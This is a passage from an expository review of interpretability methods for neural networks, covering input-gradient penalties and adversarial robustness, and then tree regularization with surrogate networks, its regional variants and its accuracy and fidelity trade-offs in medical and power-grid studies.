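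*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists a top ImageNet score of 62.12% at 4/255, more than ten points above the gradient penalty's 51.58%, though with a larger network. The newest entries on the leaderboard date from 2024, so higher scores may be possible. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* reports substantially beating earlier ImageNet records with very large networks and web-scale data. Bunzel also found that the 30 ImageNet networks on the leaderboard were on average 8.5 points less accurate on unaltered images than ordinary networks of the same design.

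Researchers are still developing gradient penalties. *Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation* (2025) uses a different measure of the size of the gradients of all a network's outputs, and reports better accuracy and robustness than older penalties on two datasets of small photographs. Calculating the penalty only at intervals during training made the extra time negligible.

### Robust networks can still use irrelevant features

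Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (*Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density*, 2024) argue that a model trained with an input gradient penalty still relies on some fragile features. A classifier calculates a raw score for each label before turning the scores into probabilities. If the penalty smooths only the true label's score, the other labels' scores can still depend heavily on irrelevant parts of the image. Yang and colleagues instead penalize the gradient of a quantity that combines all the scores.

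Their derivation does not fit double backpropagation exactly, because the cross-entropy already depends on every label's score. Raising one label's score lowers the other labels' probabilities. The experiments are more informative. In BlockMNIST, each image contains a digit and a meaningless block, one above the other in random order. The gradient penalty raised accuracy under a multi-step attack from 0% to 21.14%, but a measure of how much the block contributed to predictions fell only from 3.657 to 3.461. That measure fell to 2.259 with Yang and colleagues' penalty and to 2.313 with multi-step adversarial training.

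The gradient penalty had mixed results on natural confounds. In a set of celebrity photographs where hair color is correlated with gender, it raised worst-group accuracy from 49.90% to 82.66%, close to the new method's 85.62%. On the waterbird photographs, the penalty lowered worst-group accuracy from 62.90% to 58.18%. A uniform penalty applies to every feature, relevant or not, so there is no particular reason to expect it to remove the irrelevant ones.

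### Whether robustness makes a network easier to understand

Ross and Doshi-Velez suspected that progress on either robustness or interpretability would bring progress on the other. To them, the regularized networks' gradients looked smoother and made more intuitive sense, but they had no measurements to support this. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues later supplied some by measuring how the size of the gradient correlated with the edges in the image. The correlation was about −0.45 for the ordinary Swin Transformer and about +0.56 with either the gradient penalty or adversarial training, both of which also produced gradients that visibly resembled the photographs.

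They also tried the reverse, training a network to align its gradients with image edges without directly penalizing the gradients' size. Robust accuracy rose from zero to 35.02%, so image-like gradients can help make a network robust. But when they aligned only the gradients' absolute values, which many visual explanations display, the network was not robust. It had learned gradients that matched the edges in absolute value but flipped rapidly between positive and negative.

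Smoothness does have a more modest benefit for explanations. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, link lower curvature to gradient explanations that change less when the input changes slightly. They found that this benefit often does not extend to explanations based on a transformer's attention weights. A stable explanation may still show a network relying on something irrelevant, as the BlockMNIST networks did.

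Robustness also does not guarantee that a network sorts images as people do. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reaches that conclusion using images generated from four adversarially trained ImageNet networks, and its evaluation includes another 17 robust networks. In the 2018 study, people answered questions only about digits.

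## Training networks that a small decision tree can imitate

An input gradient shows a doctor which features matter for one patient, but not how the network turns them into a prediction. A doctor who knows that a prediction depended on breathing rate and age still can't work out what the network would predict for someone who is 65 and takes 30 breaths a minute. Wu and colleagues therefore aimed for simulability as Zachary Lipton defined it in 2016, meaning that a person could work through the whole calculation by hand.

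Unlike a small decision tree, a neural network with even a few dozen units does not meet that standard. Researchers had long fitted trees to trained networks, but ordinary training does not favor networks that are easy to imitate. Because networks with different weights often predict about equally well, Wu and colleagues looked for one that a small tree could approximate. Their penalty, tree regularization, grows with the size of the tree needed to imitate the network.

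### Average path length

To measure that size, the training program runs the network on the training examples and rounds each predicted probability to a yes or a no. It fits a decision tree to those answers, then prunes the tree from the bottom up, removing a branch whenever doing so reduces the error on validation examples. Finally, it calculates the average path length, which is the average number of tests an example passes through.

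The tree in the earlier example tests for a breathing rate above 28 and then, only if the rate is that high, for an age over 70. If 70 of 100 patients have a rate of 28 or less, they need one test each and the other 30 need two, so the average path length is (70 × 1 + 30 × 2) / 100 = 1.3. Adding a third test that applied to only five patients would give the tree three tests instead of two, but raise the average path length only to 1.35. Wu and colleagues preferred this measure to the size of the whole tree because a tree with short paths for most patients is still quick to use, even if a few outliers need longer ones.

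### Estimating the length with a second network

The average path length can't go directly into the loss, because training relies on the gradient, which measures how a small change in each weight would affect the loss. A small change usually doesn't flip any of the network's yes-or-no answers, so the tree and its average path length stay the same. When an answer does flip, both may change abruptly. The path length's gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined where the path length jumps.

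Wu and colleagues' solution was a surrogate network, a small network that takes all the main network's weights as input and estimates the average path length. It learns from saved sets of weights whose true path lengths the program has calculated, by minimizing

Σⱼ (Ω(Wⱼ) − Ω̂(Wⱼ))² + ε × (sum of the surrogate's squared weights)

Here Wⱼ is one saved set of weights, Ω is the true average path length, Ω̂ is the surrogate's estimate and ε is a small constant. The main network then minimizes its prediction loss plus λ × Ω̂(W), which is possible because the surrogate is differentiable.

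The weak point is the size of the surrogate's input. The largest sepsis network had 41,400 weights, so a surrogate with 25 hidden units, the size Wu and colleagues used, needs over a million weights to take them as input. It typically learned from about 100 examples. If its estimates are wrong, training can lower the estimate without shortening the tree.

Wu and colleagues added training examples for the surrogate from random weights and from separate training runs without the penalty. They also retrained the surrogate at intervals and discarded old examples because the network had changed since then. A larger surrogate with 100 hidden units overfitted. Its estimates were very accurate for a few iterations and then quickly got worse.

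### Tests on patients and speech

In a demonstration with two features, the true boundary between the classes was a parabola. Strong L1 and L2 penalties flattened the network's boundary into a straight line. Tree regularization produced a boundary of horizontal and vertical steps, which a tree can reproduce in a few tests because each test compares one feature with a threshold.

The main experiments used gated recurrent unit (GRU) networks, which read a sequence one step at a time and carry forward a list of numbers called the state. There were three real tasks:

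- **Sepsis:** predicting five outcomes, including death and mechanical ventilation, from 35 hourly measurements of 11,786 intensive care patients.
- **HIV:** predicting 15 outcomes, such as whether a therapy worked, from the records of 53,236 patients at intervals of four to six months.
- **Speech:** detecting sounds that stop the flow of air, such as "b" and "g", in the TIMIT recordings of 630 speakers.

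When the trees were short, tree regularization gave better predictions than L1 or L2. The AUC was 0.05 to 0.1 higher on sepsis at path lengths of 2 to 10, and on speech at path lengths of 20 to 30. For predicting dangerously low immune cell counts in HIV patients, it was 0.03 to 0.15 higher at path lengths of 10 to 15.

Fidelity, the share of test examples on which the tree and the network agree, ranged from 0.81 for deaths in hospital to 0.93 for several other outcomes. It was 0.85 on speech.

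A sepsis specialist found the tree for ventilation sensible because it used breathing rate and measurements of oxygen and carbon dioxide. The tree for deaths in hospital was stranger, predicting high mortality for some young patients without organ failure and low mortality for some with it. This led to hypotheses about how variables missing from the records might have affected the model, much as the asthma rule had led Caruana's team to ask about intensive care. For HIV, clinicians confirmed that the initial amount of virus and the number of earlier treatments were useful predictors of trouble keeping to a prescription.

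These comments suggest that the trees can expose a suspicious pattern. But the comments come from a few collaborators, and Wu and colleagues did not measure how accurately or quickly clinicians could work through a tree.

### The cost in accuracy

Wu and colleagues wrote that their models were easier to simulate "without sacrificing predictive power". The results in their appendix are more mixed. The table shows results for predicting ventilation, but the path lengths are totals for all five sepsis outcomes, so 61 means about 12 tests per outcome.

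| Model | AUC for ventilation | Total path length |
|---|---|---|
| GRU, 100 states, no penalty | 0.878 | 94 |
| GRU, 100 states, λ = 70 | 0.881 | 61 |
| GRU, 100 states, λ = 2,000 | 0.834 | 48 |
| GRU, 100 states, λ = 5,000 | 0.675 | 26 |
| GRU, 15 states, no penalty | 0.891 | 61 |
| GRU, 5 states, no penalty | 0.880 | 45 |
| Standalone decision tree | 0.851 | 76 |
| Logistic regression | 0.824 | 32 |

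The results with a moderate penalty support the claim. The penalty shortened the path by a third with no loss of AUC, and the network beat a longer standalone tree. (The gain of 0.003 means little with 294 test patients.) But with a strong penalty, at about five tests per outcome, the network was far worse than logistic regression, whose path was only slightly longer, which contradicts the claim. The sepsis specialist read trees from the network with λ at 2,000, which had already lost 0.044 of AUC.

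An unpenalized GRU with only five states matched the AUC of the moderately penalized network and had a shorter path, so choosing a smaller network would have worked at least as well here. The experiments support the narrower claim that when a large network has to be imitable by a short tree, tree regularization usually reduces accuracy less than L1 or L2 does.

Wu and colleagues also tried a hybrid in which the GRU corrects the predictions of a hidden Markov model, a simpler model that assigns each time step to one of a fixed number of states. On ventilation, the hybrid reached an AUC of 0.88 at a path length of 28, compared with a path length of 60 for a GRU alone. But the path length covers only the GRU's part, so someone simulating the whole prediction would also have to work through the Markov model.

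### One tree for each region

A single tree may have to be long because different groups of patients need different rules. In *Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks* (2019, presented at AAAI 2020), Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues divided the inputs into regions that people had chosen in advance and fitted a separate tree to each. In intensive care, for example, the regions were levels of organ failure or types of hospital unit. They still trained only one network, but used a surrogate for each region to estimate the length of that region's tree.

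Penalizing the sum of the path lengths, the obvious choice, can ruin predictions in the simpler regions. Suppose one region has a path length of 1 and another has 5. Predicting the same label for everyone in the first region removes one test from the total, and may reduce accuracy less than shortening the second tree by one test. In the researchers' trials, training did reduce whole regions to a single label, which in a hospital would make the model useless for one group of patients.

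Penalizing only the longest tree avoids this, but it slowed training. Two regions seemed to alternate, one growing more complex to improve accuracy while the penalty simplified the other. On public datasets, training took around 900 passes through the data, nine times as many as with other penalties.

The researchers solved this with SparseMax, a function that turns a list of numbers into weights by finding the closest list of non-negative numbers that add up to 1. For path lengths of 5, 4.6 and 2, the weights are 0.7, 0.3 and 0, so the penalty applies to both complex regions at once and not to the simple one. Training reached almost the same results as penalizing the longest tree, in about a tenth of the passes.

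In a toy test, the true boundary followed five rectangles, some shifted up and some down, and the network was trained on only 250 noisy points. Regional regularization with SparseMax reached an accuracy of 0.931 with an average path length of 8.2 per region. Global tree regularization, which uses one tree, reached 0.845 with a path length of 6.3. Regional regularization that summed the regions' path lengths instead of using SparseMax reached 0.917 with a path length of 10.1. The regional methods had an advantage because the researchers supplied the boundaries between the rectangles.

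Regional regularization also did best on four public datasets. Giving the global method the region number as an extra feature did not help it on those datasets. But the regions there came from automatic clustering, and the researchers considered it essential that regions make sense to people. The medical experiments are more relevant. An intensive care specialist said the regions matched the categories of patients they already used, and suggested new ones. An HIV specialist compared two trees for high-risk patients, one from the regularized network and one trained directly on the data, and preferred the first because it used more genetic information about the virus.

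### Whether repeated runs agree

An explanation is hard to trust if training the network again produces a different one. The 2018 paper reported that strongly regularized trees were stable. On synthetic data, seven of ten runs from different starting points produced trees with exactly the same structure, and the other three were similar. With a very weak penalty, the trees varied widely.

In the regional paper, Wu and colleagues wrote that even in the original method, with one surrogate, the estimates were very sensitive to settings such as the learning rate, and that repeated runs often found different solutions, "making tree regularization unreliable". In *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization*, a longer paper posted the same month, Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2019) repeated the seven-in-ten result but attributed the instability to the regional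 version. They said a simple way of training the surrogate had been enough for a single tree.

The two findings can both be true. The synthetic labels followed one short rule, and a strong penalty leaves few other trees to find. The synthetic result is weak evidence about hospital data, where many different trees may do about equally well. The 2018 paper reports that sepsis runs gave nearly identical trees, but it gives no count.

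Wu and colleagues found several ways to make the surrogates more accurate. They created new training examples by averaging recent sets of weights in random proportions, which cut the mean squared error of the estimates from 0.069 to 0.015. The standard tree-fitting software was partly random, so the same network could get trees of different lengths. Removing that randomness cut the error from 0.116 to 0.024. Pruning and smaller training steps also helped. They tried methods that need no surrogate, such as estimating gradients from trial changes to the weights, but these were too slow or got stuck in poor solutions.

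In the 2021 journal version, Wu and colleagues added benchmark image datasets and kept the phrase "without sacrificing predictive power" in the abstract.

### Training cost and a simpler penalty

In 2018, a pass through the speech data took 3,977 seconds with tree regularization and 2,116 with L2. Retraining the surrogate only every 25 passes reduced the tree regularization average to 2,191 seconds. The later methods train their surrogates more carefully and take more computing time. On the intensive care data, a pass with L2 took 2.4 seconds. Each update of a single surrogate took 5.9 seconds to prepare the examples and 21.4 seconds to train on them. With five regional surrogates, the same steps took 6.6 and 39.9 seconds. The total time depends on how often the surrogates need updating.

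In a survey of methods that combine neural networks and decision trees, Li, Song and colleagues (2022) criticize the surrogate for long training times and cumbersome tuning. They add that the penalty reduces accuracy somewhat and contributes little to interpretability, since the tree still only approximates a finished network. Their complaint about tuning is fair, given the developers' own account, but the one about interpretability is too strong if the penalty makes the approximation much better.

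Schaaf, Huber and Maucher (2019), in *Enhancing Decision Tree based Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks through L1-Orthogonal Regularization*, proposed a penalty that needs no surrogate:

λ₁ Σₗ ‖Wₗ‖₁ + λ₂ Σₗ ‖WₗᵀWₗ − I‖₁

Wₗ is the table of weights in layer l, with one column for each unit. The double bars mean the sum of absolute values, and I is a table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The first term pushes each unit to use few inputs. A unit that uses only one feature draws a boundary at a threshold of that feature, as a test in a tree does. The second term penalizes overlap between the inputs that different units use. For two units, it is 0 if their weights are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and 2 if both have weights (1, 0).

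Schaaf and colleagues compared this penalty with L1, orthogonal and tree regularization on datasets with up to 100,000 examples, and reported that it produced shorter trees and higher fidelity. The penalty is easy to calculate, but the argument for it applies directly only to the first layer, because units in later layers combine the outputs of other units instead of the original features. It also doesn't directly control path length, because it is calculated without measuring the tree.

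### When the tree and the network disagree

If a tree agrees with the network 90% of the time, it mispredicts the network's output for one patient in ten. Wu and colleagues reply that perfect agreement would be undesirable because the network would then be no better than a small tree, and they hope the network does better on difficult examples. This reply works only if the network is usually right when the two disagree, and they did not report how often it was.

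An application to electricity grids offers some evidence. In *An Interpretable Power System Transient Stability Assessment Method with Expert Guiding Neural-Regression-Tree*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2024) trained a GRU to predict whether a grid would remain stable after a fault. They used 2,000 simulated cases from a simplified model of a regional grid in China. The table gives their results for ordinary tree regularization, in percent.

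| Penalty strength | Network accuracy | Tree accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 97.0 | 79.3 | 81.0 |
| 0.1 | 94.5 | 81.7 | 84.5 |
| 1 | 93.1 | 89.0 | 93.9 |
| 10 | 79.2 | 80.5 | 95.8 |
| 100 | 37.7 | 37.0 | 99.3 |

At strength 1, the network and the tree disagreed on 6.1% of cases. Because there are only two possible answers, exactly one of them was right in each disagreement. The network's accuracy was 4.1 points higher, so the network alone was right in about 5.1% of all cases and the tree alone in about 1.0%. The network was therefore right in roughly five of every six disagreements. But the tree cannot explain the network's correct answers in those cases, which may be where an operator most wants an explanation. Running both models would at least identify the disagreements.

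The table also contains an answer to part of the survey's criticism. Raising the strength from 0.001 to 1 lowered the network's accuracy by 3.9 points and raised fidelity by 12.9. At strength 100, fidelity was almost perfect because the network and the tree made the same mistakes, so a fidelity figure means little without the accuracy figure.

Wang and colleagues' surrogate took 126,452 weights as input. They reduced its average error from 1.12 to 0.72 tests by adding noisy copies of the weights to its training examples and giving less importance to early examples. They also gave the tree extra features from power engineering, such as the sine of a generator's angle, so that it could follow curved boundaries and still make sense to engineers. At strength 1, these features raised the network's accuracy to 94.3%, the tree's to 92.6% and fidelity to 97.1%.

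Their tree also predicts the network's probability instead of its yes-or-no answer. They point out that with ordinary tree regularization, the network's probability that a grid will stay stable could rise from 53% to 97% during training without changing the tree's rule. In *A Gap Between Decision Trees and Neural Networks*, Kumar (2026) proves that matching a tree's output can take a far more complex network than matching its yes-or-no decisions. The proof covers networks with one hidden layer of unlimited width, with complexity measured by the total size of the weights needed. A network of finite complexity can reproduce a tree's decisions exactly for a box-shaped region if a threshold turns the network's smooth output into a yes or a no. Reproducing the tree's output itself, which jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge of the box, takes infinite complexity.

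The theorem doesn't apply directly to the networks in the medical experiments, which had a different structure. But their fidelity scores also measure only how often the tree and the network give the same yes-or-no answer, while AUC depends on how the network's probabilities rank the patients. A tree could match nearly all the answers and still not explain why the network ranked one patient above another.
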